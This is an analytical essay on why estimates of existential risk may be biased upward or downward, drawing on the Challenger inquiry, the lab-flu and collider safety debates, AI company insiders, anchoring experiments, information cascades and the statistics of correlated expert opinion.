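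The pseudonymous blogger titotal suggests in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI safety researchers may want to believe that the risk is high, and that they are saving humanity instead of "merely working on technical software problems." This is plausible, but titotal presents it as a guess, one possible bias among many, and gives no evidence of its size.

A higher estimate isn't always better for morale, because at 99% the work may seem hopeless. If the chance that the work helps is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the risk, then the value of the work is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and the same at 90% as at 10%. On this simple assumption, the wish to do important work pulls very low estimates up and very high ones down.

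Bostrom has argued that so many people might live in the future that even a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives today. A researcher who accepts this has little need for a high estimate, since even a 0.1% risk could justify a career. But pandemic researchers and AI researchers apply to the same donors, so they may still want their own risk to look large beside the others.

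Status among colleagues is harder to measure than salary. Cremer writes that effective altruists with status get long podcast interviews and hear that their time is unusually valuable, rather than driving faster cars. In 2019 someone leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored individuals by their expected usefulness to the movement, with "being value-aligned" as one of the criteria. It gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI or for the movement's own organisations.

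The person who initiated the draft told Cremer that the movement had discarded the measure, but the draft is still unusually direct evidence of what some people in a central organisation thought worth rewarding. The measure concerned topics and loyalties, so a researcher who put AI risk at 2% could have scored well by working on it. But that researcher might struggle to explain to colleagues why they chose the subject, which could put pressure on them to raise their estimate.

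Young AI safety researchers may find it hard to earn recognition outside their own community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how newcomers can train, find funding and publish without leaving it. Someone who spends five years this way may have few of the journal articles that a university department would want, and so has more to lose by falling out with funders.

The usual reply is that many of these people could earn more elsewhere. This is a good reply for machine learning specialists at charities, since AI companies would often pay them several times as much. It is weaker for philosophers, who have few well-paid alternatives, and fails for safety researchers already on AI company salaries. Higher pay elsewhere also doesn't rule out status as a motive, since people in many professions accept low pay for work that their friends admire.

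Low pay also makes selection stronger. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may stay in a better-paid software job, while someone who puts it at 30% accepts the lower salary. Researchers who give up more to do this work are less likely to be motivated by money, and their beliefs are likely to be less typical.

### Clicks on bad news

The best experimental evidence that the media reward gloom comes from Upworthy, an American website that specialised in viral stories. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to different visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, covering about 105,000 story versions, 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

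Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so a 2.3% relative increase from one more negative word meant three or four extra clicks per 10,000 views. Because the headlines were randomised, the words very likely caused the difference. A publisher with millions of readers would care about an effect of that size, but a scientist deciding whether to put a risk at 5% or 10% has much less reason to.

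The finding doesn't carry over easily to estimates of catastrophe. Robertson and colleagues counted negative words and didn't compare headlines that gave different probabilities of extinction, such as 1% and 20%. They also found that words expressing sadness increased clicks but words expressing fear reduced them, and warnings of extinction mostly express fear. The data are from 2013 to 2015 and from a single site with an uplifting tone, where bad news may have stood out more.

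Clicks go to the publisher, so they could raise an estimate only if journalists preferred people with high estimates, those people valued the attention, and the attention influenced what they said next. Only the last step is an incentive effect on the estimator. It is most plausible for people who sell books or give paid talks, and least plausible for anonymous survey respondents.

### Warnings as advertising

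Critics also say that AI companies warn of doom to advertise their products. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and turns them into fears. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, applied a similar idea to OpenAI in *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be* (2023). A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and business customers may worry about being left without it.

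If the warnings were a sales tactic, they should have begun when there were products to sell, and they should come mainly from the companies selling them. Companies with similar products should all find the tactic useful.

The timing does not fit the explanation that high risk estimates are marketing for AI products. Bostrom's 2002 estimate and the 2008 Oxford survey came long before companies sold chatbots. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, although he may have been building support for the venture.

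The highest estimates don't come from people at companies that sell AI. In Bensinger's survey, the median estimate was far higher at MIRI, which had no AI product to promote, than at OpenAI. MIRI depends on donations, though, so it has a different incentive. Hinton gave his warnings after he had left Google. LeCun dismissed the danger for years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which had as much reason as its rivals to make its models look powerful.

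The advertising theory is more convincing as an explanation of how companies choose their words. An executive can sincerely believe in a 10% risk and also notice that talking about it doesn't put investors off. A press office may prefer to publish a warning about extremely powerful future systems than one about faults in the current product. Companies also have commercial reasons to play risks down, so the theory may explain some of their statements, but it explains very little about the estimates of academics, forecasters and people who want the companies to stop.

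### How to detect an incentive effect

Separating the effect of incentives from that of selection would require recording researchers' estimates before and after they receive a reward. Funders are well placed to do this. Suppose a foundation scores 200 grant applications, funds the top 50 and privately asks every applicant for a probability of catastrophe, once when they apply and again two years later. The applicants ranked 45th and 55th are probably much alike, so if those just above the cutoff later give higher estimates than those just below it, the grant probably caused the difference.

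| Comparison | If funders only pick people who agree | If funding changes what people say |
|---|---|---|
| The same person before and after a grant | No change caused by the grant | The estimate rises |
| Narrow winners and narrow losers, two years later | Similar estimates | Winners give higher estimates |
| Grantees after their funder disappears | Estimates hold, but some people leave the field | Estimates fall |

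Even a clear result would need some interpretation, because a grant pays for time to study, and a winner who reads for two years may raise an estimate because of the evidence. Asking for both a private estimate and one for publication would help distinguish the two causes, since new evidence should change both estimates, while a wish to please the funder should mostly change the public one.

Sudden losses of funding are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether funding raises risk estimates. The FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to MIT Technology Review, and it shut down that November. If its money had been raising grantees' estimates, those estimates should then have fallen relative to those of similar researchers with other funders. Comparing grantees' 2022 and 2023 estimates alone would not isolate the effect of funding, because OpenAI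 released ChatGPT in the month the fund closed and many people revised their views of AI.

The nuclear field also had a funding shock in 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation, for decades one of the largest private funders of nuclear security work, announced that it would withdraw. If funding encourages high estimates, the specialists it had supported should have given lower estimates of the risk of nuclear war afterward. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which could have raised estimates regardless of funding, so this test would also need a comparison group with other sources of income.

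None of the surveys described so far compared people's estimates before and after they gained or lost funding, so they cannot show whether money has raised anyone's estimate, or by how much.

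## Why insiders and institutions may state risks too low

Financial and career incentives can lower estimates as well as raise them. The people who know a hazardous technology best are often those who build it, run it or are responsible for it, and a high estimate could lead to a cancelled launch, a lost grant or a closed laboratory.

An insider's low estimate may still be right, since engineers who have spent ten years on a machine know about safeguards that its critics don't. Checking the estimate requires an outcome to compare it with. People who study catastrophes rarely have one, but they do for the Space Shuttle.

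### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

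Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Estimator | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers probably knew the engine at least as well as Marshall's did, but their employer sold it, and their estimate was about 33 times lower. Four answers, some from informal interviews, don't establish a rule, but these vary more with the estimators' interests than with their expertise.

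NASA had better evidence. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might get the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, said "Statistics don't count for anything," according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

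Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. He didn't choose between them, but he described how sincere people could have come to believe it. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets a third of the way through their radius. In a test, a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three, even though the design did not allow for any erosion. After each safe landing, they were more willing to accept the same fault on the next flight.

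The flights after *Challenger* are a fairer test of the two estimates than the accident itself, because the engineers spoke to Feynman after it and hindsight may have raised their numbers. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one was 67%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about 0.1%, and that ignores the improvements NASA made after 1986.

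The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the shuttle program. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards. The later figure may be too high, since at a steady risk of 1 in 10 there was only an 8% chance that all 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last would return safely. Even so, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed risk analysis just before that last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, because even honest analysts would have underrated the faults that later destroyed two shuttles.

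Nuclear power has a similar record. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of its kind, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation in the United States. Reactors worldwide have had three in about 15,000 years of operation, four times the predicted rate. The study left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident and the kind of operator error that caused Chernobyl.

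These cases do not show how often insiders understate risks. A presidential commission investigated the *Challenger* accident because the shuttle was destroyed, but nobody appoints a commission to investigate an organisation that correctly called a risk small.

### Laboratory-made influenza

In 2011 virologists at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued against such work in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports their estimate as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, disagreed, and calculated in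 *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection would escape his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years.

Both sides multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads. They also started from the same American records, which listed four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance of onward spread. Fouchier made these reductions:

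| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Count only viruses, which had caused none of the infections, and only the ten people with access to his laboratory | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
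| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 |
| The altered virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

Together these assumptions lower the risk by a factor of about 40 million. The factor of 10 and the two factors of 100 account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier called his estimates conservative, but he admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures worked, and wrote that he assumed a factor of at least 10.

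Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary and thought that vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, not 100. They added that drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even strict quarantine can cut the spread by a factor of ten at most. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless. Vaccinating that laboratory's staff would not have protected the people who received the material.

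The absence of viral infections is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Under a standard rule, something that has not happened in N years of observation could still plausibly have an annual rate as high as 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, close to the rate that Fouchier wanted to replace. He added that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* puts the number of laboratories doing related bird flu research in 2017 at 14. Even if all of them had worked for ten years without an infection, the rule would allow a rate of about 2% per laboratory per year.

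Fouchier declared that he worked in the field, that the European Union and the US government funded his research, and that he held a patent on a related technique. These interests may have affected what he emphasised. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote him as having earlier described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," when he was announcing a discovery and the danger made it important. Later, when critics wanted to stop the research, he argued that the virus would probably spread poorly among humans.

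His critics were not neutral either, since they called for a moratorium in the title of their paper. Their figure of 1.4 billion deaths assumes that the virus would kill 60% of those infected. That is the death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1, which could overstate the true rate because mild cases may never reach a doctor.

A later assessment was much closer to the critics' estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this kind of research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Even the lower end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure, although his was for a single laboratory with unusual precautions. Unlike the Shuttle estimates, none of these estimates has been tested against actual outcomes.

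### Particle colliders

In 1999 newspapers asked whether RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth. The main worry was a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Four physicists from MIT and Yale reviewed the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that they thought theory alone "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, said the empirical evidence also ruled it out, and saw no reason to delay the collider. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached the same conclusion.

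CERN was planning similar collisions, and public fear of the New York collider could easily have spread to its own. That gave CERN a reason to prefer a reassuring answer, although as a rival it could also have gained from a more alarming one that delayed the work in New York.

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), both safety papers on the RHIC particle collider, one by a CERN group and the other an American review, contained serious mathematical errors that understated the risk. The physicist Adrian Kent examined them in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The CERN group had derived an upper limit on the risk from the survival of the Moon and stars, and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. An early version of the American review described this limit as a hundred million times lower than safety required. Kent pointed out that a risk a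 hundred million times higher could well destroy the Earth within five years.

Even the original limit was less comforting than it sounded, because it allowed a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster over ten years of operation, or an expected 120 deaths in a world of six billion people. It was an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true risk could be zero.

Physicists may understate existential risks by following their usual habits. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes that researchers routinely ignore a hypothesis with only a 1% chance of being correct. This saves time in ordinary work, but even a one in a million chance of being wrong is alarming when the error could end the world.

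Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this problem precise, using CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as their test case. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN said in Oxford that it was less than 10^-40. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument like his has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, which is 10^31 times higher than 10^-40, and almost all of it comes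 from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The physicists replied that their case did not depend on a single theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the LHC can produce. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the planet, but Steven Giddings and Mangano argued in 2008 that white dwarfs and neutron stars would have stopped them, and those stars still exist. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. This reply is good to the extent that the arguments are independent, which is hard to judge when the same community produces and checks them. Both colliders have run safely since then, but that adds little evidence because of the anthropic shadow.

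### Climate scientists and least drama

Scientists may also understate a risk even when they have no project to protect. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama." They compared past projections with later observations and found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had underpredicted some important changes, including sea level rise. They thought norms of restraint and scepticism were responsible, because scientists lose more standing by raising a false alarm than by being too cautious.

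Their clearest case is the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 report left a possible rapid acceleration of ice flow out of its numerical sea-level projections because scientists could not yet model it well. The report explained the omission, but a reader who used only the numbers would in effect have treated that risk as zero.

Brysse and her colleagues chose their own examples and acknowledged some overpredictions. A 2020 study by Zeke Hausfather and others suggests that the tendency to underpredict doesn't affect everything climate scientists predict. They examined 17 past projections of global temperature and found 14 consistent with what happened, after allowing for actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Caution may therefore have the most effect on predictions of poorly understood extremes, which are also the most relevant to existential risk.

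### AI companies

Staff at AI companies have financial reasons to stay quiet. Many hold shares that could lose value if their warnings led to strict regulation. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these terms. Such agreements can keep the most critical people out of the public debate without changing what they believe.

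Executives also need investors to believe that their company can control what it is building. A chief executive who predicts a 30% chance of catastrophe may attract attention, as the "doom as marketing" theory supposes, but also regulators and lawsuits.

Jacob Coxon made the most direct accusation of understatement when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He had an unusually small financial stake in what he said, since he told Axios he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

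Coxon named no executives in this passage and gave no numbers, so his claim is more about tone than probability. Mild words can describe a wide range of probabilities. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 40%.

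Other insiders have given high numbers openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. (Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported his figure as under 10%.) International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of civilisational catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Two researchers in the Palisade interviews gave similar or higher figures.

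*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the *Challenger* engineers. It understates the difference between the two cases when it argues that they differ only in degree because NASA had no large statistical trials either. NASA had the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for human extinction. Another possible difference is that concern at Anthropic increases with rank, the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA. According to International Business Times, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," though this is one employee's impression.

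Coxon could still be right, since someone who says 10% in public may privately believe 40%. But a person who says 10% can understate the risk by a factor of ten at most, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. NASA management's figure, by comparison, was a thousand times lower than the engineers'.

Official statements can also sound milder because they address current AI systems rather than future ones. When CNN asked Anthropic about Hubinger's remarks, the company referred it to his follow-up post. According to Scripps News, he explained there that Anthropic had acknowledged the danger in its risk report but gave present systems little chance of gaining such power. Coxon agreed that current models pose no risk of extinction, but he and Hubinger were worried about systems that do not exist yet.

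### When to expect understatement

People have the strongest reason to understate a risk when a high number would stop their work. NASA's claim about crewed flights comes from a safety analysis for launching a spacecraft with a plutonium power supply. Fouchier used his estimate to argue that his research should restart, and the RHIC reviewers concluded that their collider should start on time. Whether Anthropic could release anything did not depend on Hubinger's 10%. If this explanation is right, a company's formal assessment of a model it wants to release deserves more suspicion than its employees' personal estimates, although nobody has yet compared the two systematically.

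Understatement is also more likely when an estimate is the product of many safety factors that nobody has measured. Someone who wants a low answer can make each factor slightly generous without writing down an absurd number. If seven factors are each three times too favourable, the result is 3^7, or about 2,200, times too low. Outside reviewers can catch this if they do not depend on the project. At NASA, the independent consultant gave the highest of the four engine estimates.

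Honest analysts also miss ways in which things can fail. The reactor and Shuttle records suggest that early engineering estimates can be too low by a factor of roughly four to ten for this reason alone. The engineers added up the failures they could think of, so anything they missed made the total too low. Someone who states a personal credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe, without adding up specific failures, may already have allowed for the unknown, or may have allowed too much. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the same correction to that credence.

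## Anchoring, deference and agreement within communities

A number that someone has just seen can change their next estimate even if the number is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

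People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people estimate a complex system's chance of failure by starting from the small chance that any one part will fail, and then adjust too little. If a machine has 100 independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, but few people who start at 1% will adjust that far. Yudkowsky (2008) discussed the Reactor Safety Study, which underestimated core melts, in connection with anchoring, and thought its method was extremely susceptible to human error.

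### The same people, a different format

Changing how the question was asked produced the largest measured shift in existential risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the XPT, also surveyed 912 college graduates, "largely from the UK and US," according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

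FRI then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. According to FRI's description, quoted by titotal, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
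| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The drop for extinction from any cause is about 13.6 on the log-odds scale. In the earlier model of entry to the field, a shift of 3 raised the median from 1% to 17%.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. titotal thinks anchoring could work in both directions. "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries, while everyday percentages nearly always fall between 1 and 100, which could discourage people from writing 0.00001%.

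The examples clearly had some influence. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, describes another version that left out the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still listed. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk was very low. If they only meant "very low", it would be a mistake to treat 1 in 30 million as a considered probability.

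Percentages can be just as misleading. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

The experiment shows that answers depend heavily on format. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so the experiment cannot show which answer is right, but at least one of the two medians must be badly wrong. If the truth were midway between them on a logarithmic scale, at about 1 in 17,000, each would be off by a factor of almost 900. If it were anywhere else, one of them would be further off.

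Comparisons with rare events can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to his answer of one in 50,000. Rare examples therefore don't always lower estimates. But this was one person answering one question, and the answer can be checked against records of deaths from stings.

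As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the format test with experts or with superforecasters, generalists who have done very well on short-range forecasting questions. Their estimates would probably shift less than the public's, since many had settled views and more practice with small probabilities. But even a much smaller shift could greatly lower their estimates. If the experts' median of 6% for extinction fell by a factor of 750, instead of the public's 750,000, it would be 1 in 12,500.

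### Prominent numbers as anchors

Toby Ord's "one in six", from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is probably the best-known estimate of total existential risk. Ord warned in the book that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Readers will remember one in six more easily than this warning or the exact definition.

Papers that cite an estimate sometimes leave out what it measured or who gave it. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's figure as the probability of human extinction by 2100, although his estimate also included permanent losses that people would survive and covered a full hundred years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the experts' median, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A reader who sees only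 the 3% figure has a different anchor from one who sees both.

A prominent number can influence people's estimates even if nobody copies it. Suppose people give 30% weight to Ord's figure and 70% to their own reading of the evidence, averaging the two in log-odds. Someone who would otherwise have said 1% now says 2.4%, and someone who would have said 50% says 38%. Low estimates rise and high ones fall, so the group appears to agree more than it otherwise would. Whether the average rises depends on what the group's estimates would have been without the anchor.

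Risk estimates for new subjects may be especially vulnerable to anchoring. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, at 5%. A few other thinkers read this and give similar numbers, and soon 5% looks like the moderate position. If the first thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the norm.

No published study appears to have measured how much Ord's figure, or any other prominent person's, shifts other people's estimates of existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes close, but it measured the effect of the talk and discussion at a Harvard event with Nate Soares, rather than of someone's estimate. The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who knew a little about the subject, but by only 3 among those who knew a great deal.

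Attendees also became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little beforehand. If prominent estimates influence people in the same way as prominent speakers, they will affect newcomers most. But Soares gave reasons, and attendees may have changed their views because they found those reasons good.

### How an information cascade starts

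People can reach a false consensus even if each of them reasons well. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in 1992, with a model in which people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

Suppose researchers take turns judging whether a new hazard is serious or negligible, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each studies private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, then announces a judgment. The hazard is in fact negligible, but the first two researchers' evidence points the wrong way, so both announce "serious".

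| Researcher | Private evidence | Odds that the hazard is serious, given everything they know | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Serious | 7 to 3 | Serious |
| Ben | Serious | 49 to 9 | Serious |
| Carla | Negligible | 7 to 3 | Serious |
| Dev | Negligible | 7 to 3 | Serious |

Carla's own evidence points to the right answer, but Anna's and Ben's announcements outweigh it, so she sensibly agrees with them. Dev knows that Carla would have said "serious" whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. A hundred researchers could all agree on the basis of only two people's evidence.

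If researchers judge in turn and go with their own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of them settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A majority vote among 100 people who judged independently would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. Cascades can just as easily settle wrongly on "negligible", so they don't push estimates in one direction.

Announcing probabilities would prevent this cascade. Anna would say 70%, Ben 84% and Carla 70%, and the drop would reveal that Carla had found contrary evidence. Dev, whose evidence also points to "negligible", would say 50%. A field that publishes credences should therefore be less prone to cascades than one that publishes only which side people take.

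This works only if Dev knows how much each person relied on the earlier estimates. If he treats the three numbers as independent, he counts Anna's evidence three times and Ben's twice. Real estimators rarely explain how much other people's estimates influenced their own.

Many of the choices people can see others make are yes-or-no, such as whether to take a job or sign a letter. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Someone deciding whether to sign could see these names, but not the probability each person had in mind. A cascade could happen in this setting, but there is no evidence that one did,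 and some signatories had thought about the question for years.

### How much fifty similar opinions are worth

Partial copying does less damage than a full cascade, but it still reduces how much a group knows. Suppose that n people each estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

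The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 50 people with a correlation of 0.5, this is 50/25.5, or about 2. Recruiting more of the same people hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
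| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Errors can be correlated even if nobody has seen anyone else's number. Two people who have never met may have read the same book, or entered the field because of the same temperament. Nobody knows the value of ρ for existential risk, because calculating it would require knowing the right answers. The 0.5 is only an illustration.

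The formula matters most for the margins of error around expert averages. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the median answer was 25% and half of the 59 answers lay between 14% and 50%. If the log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.35. One standard error either side of the median then runs from about 22% to 28% if the errors are independent, and from 8% to 56% if their correlation is 0.5.

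Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The survey's threshold for catastrophe was far lower than extinction and included losses of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues say the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A narrow interval therefore means the panel's average is fairly stable, but the truth may lie well outside it if the experts share a mistake.

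### Experiments on social influence

Jan Lorenz and three colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, some saw the average answer of their group of twelve, some saw each member's answer, and some saw neither.

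In one experiment, students who saw other participants' answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. Lorenz and his colleagues concluded that social influence can undermine the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of independent errors to cancel out in an average.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that influence can also improve estimates. They put more than 1,300 people into online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one person was connected to all the rest. Groups with equal connections became more accurate on average. Groups with a central person moved towards that person's answer, which made them more or less accurate depending on how good the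 answer was.

Simple arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Suppose five people guess 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, with a mean of 100, and the right answer is 140. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, they agree more closely but the mean is still 100. If the people at 120 and 140 stay put while the others move, the mean rises to 106. If everyone instead moves halfway to a prominent person who said 60, the mean falls to 80.

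Becker and his colleagues found that more accurate people tended to revise less, which explains the improvement. People estimating calories may have some idea of how much they know, but there is no obvious reason why stubborn people should be more accurate about extinction, where nobody gets feedback. Someone who has publicly defended an estimate of 50% for ten years may refuse to revise it for reasons unrelated to evidence.

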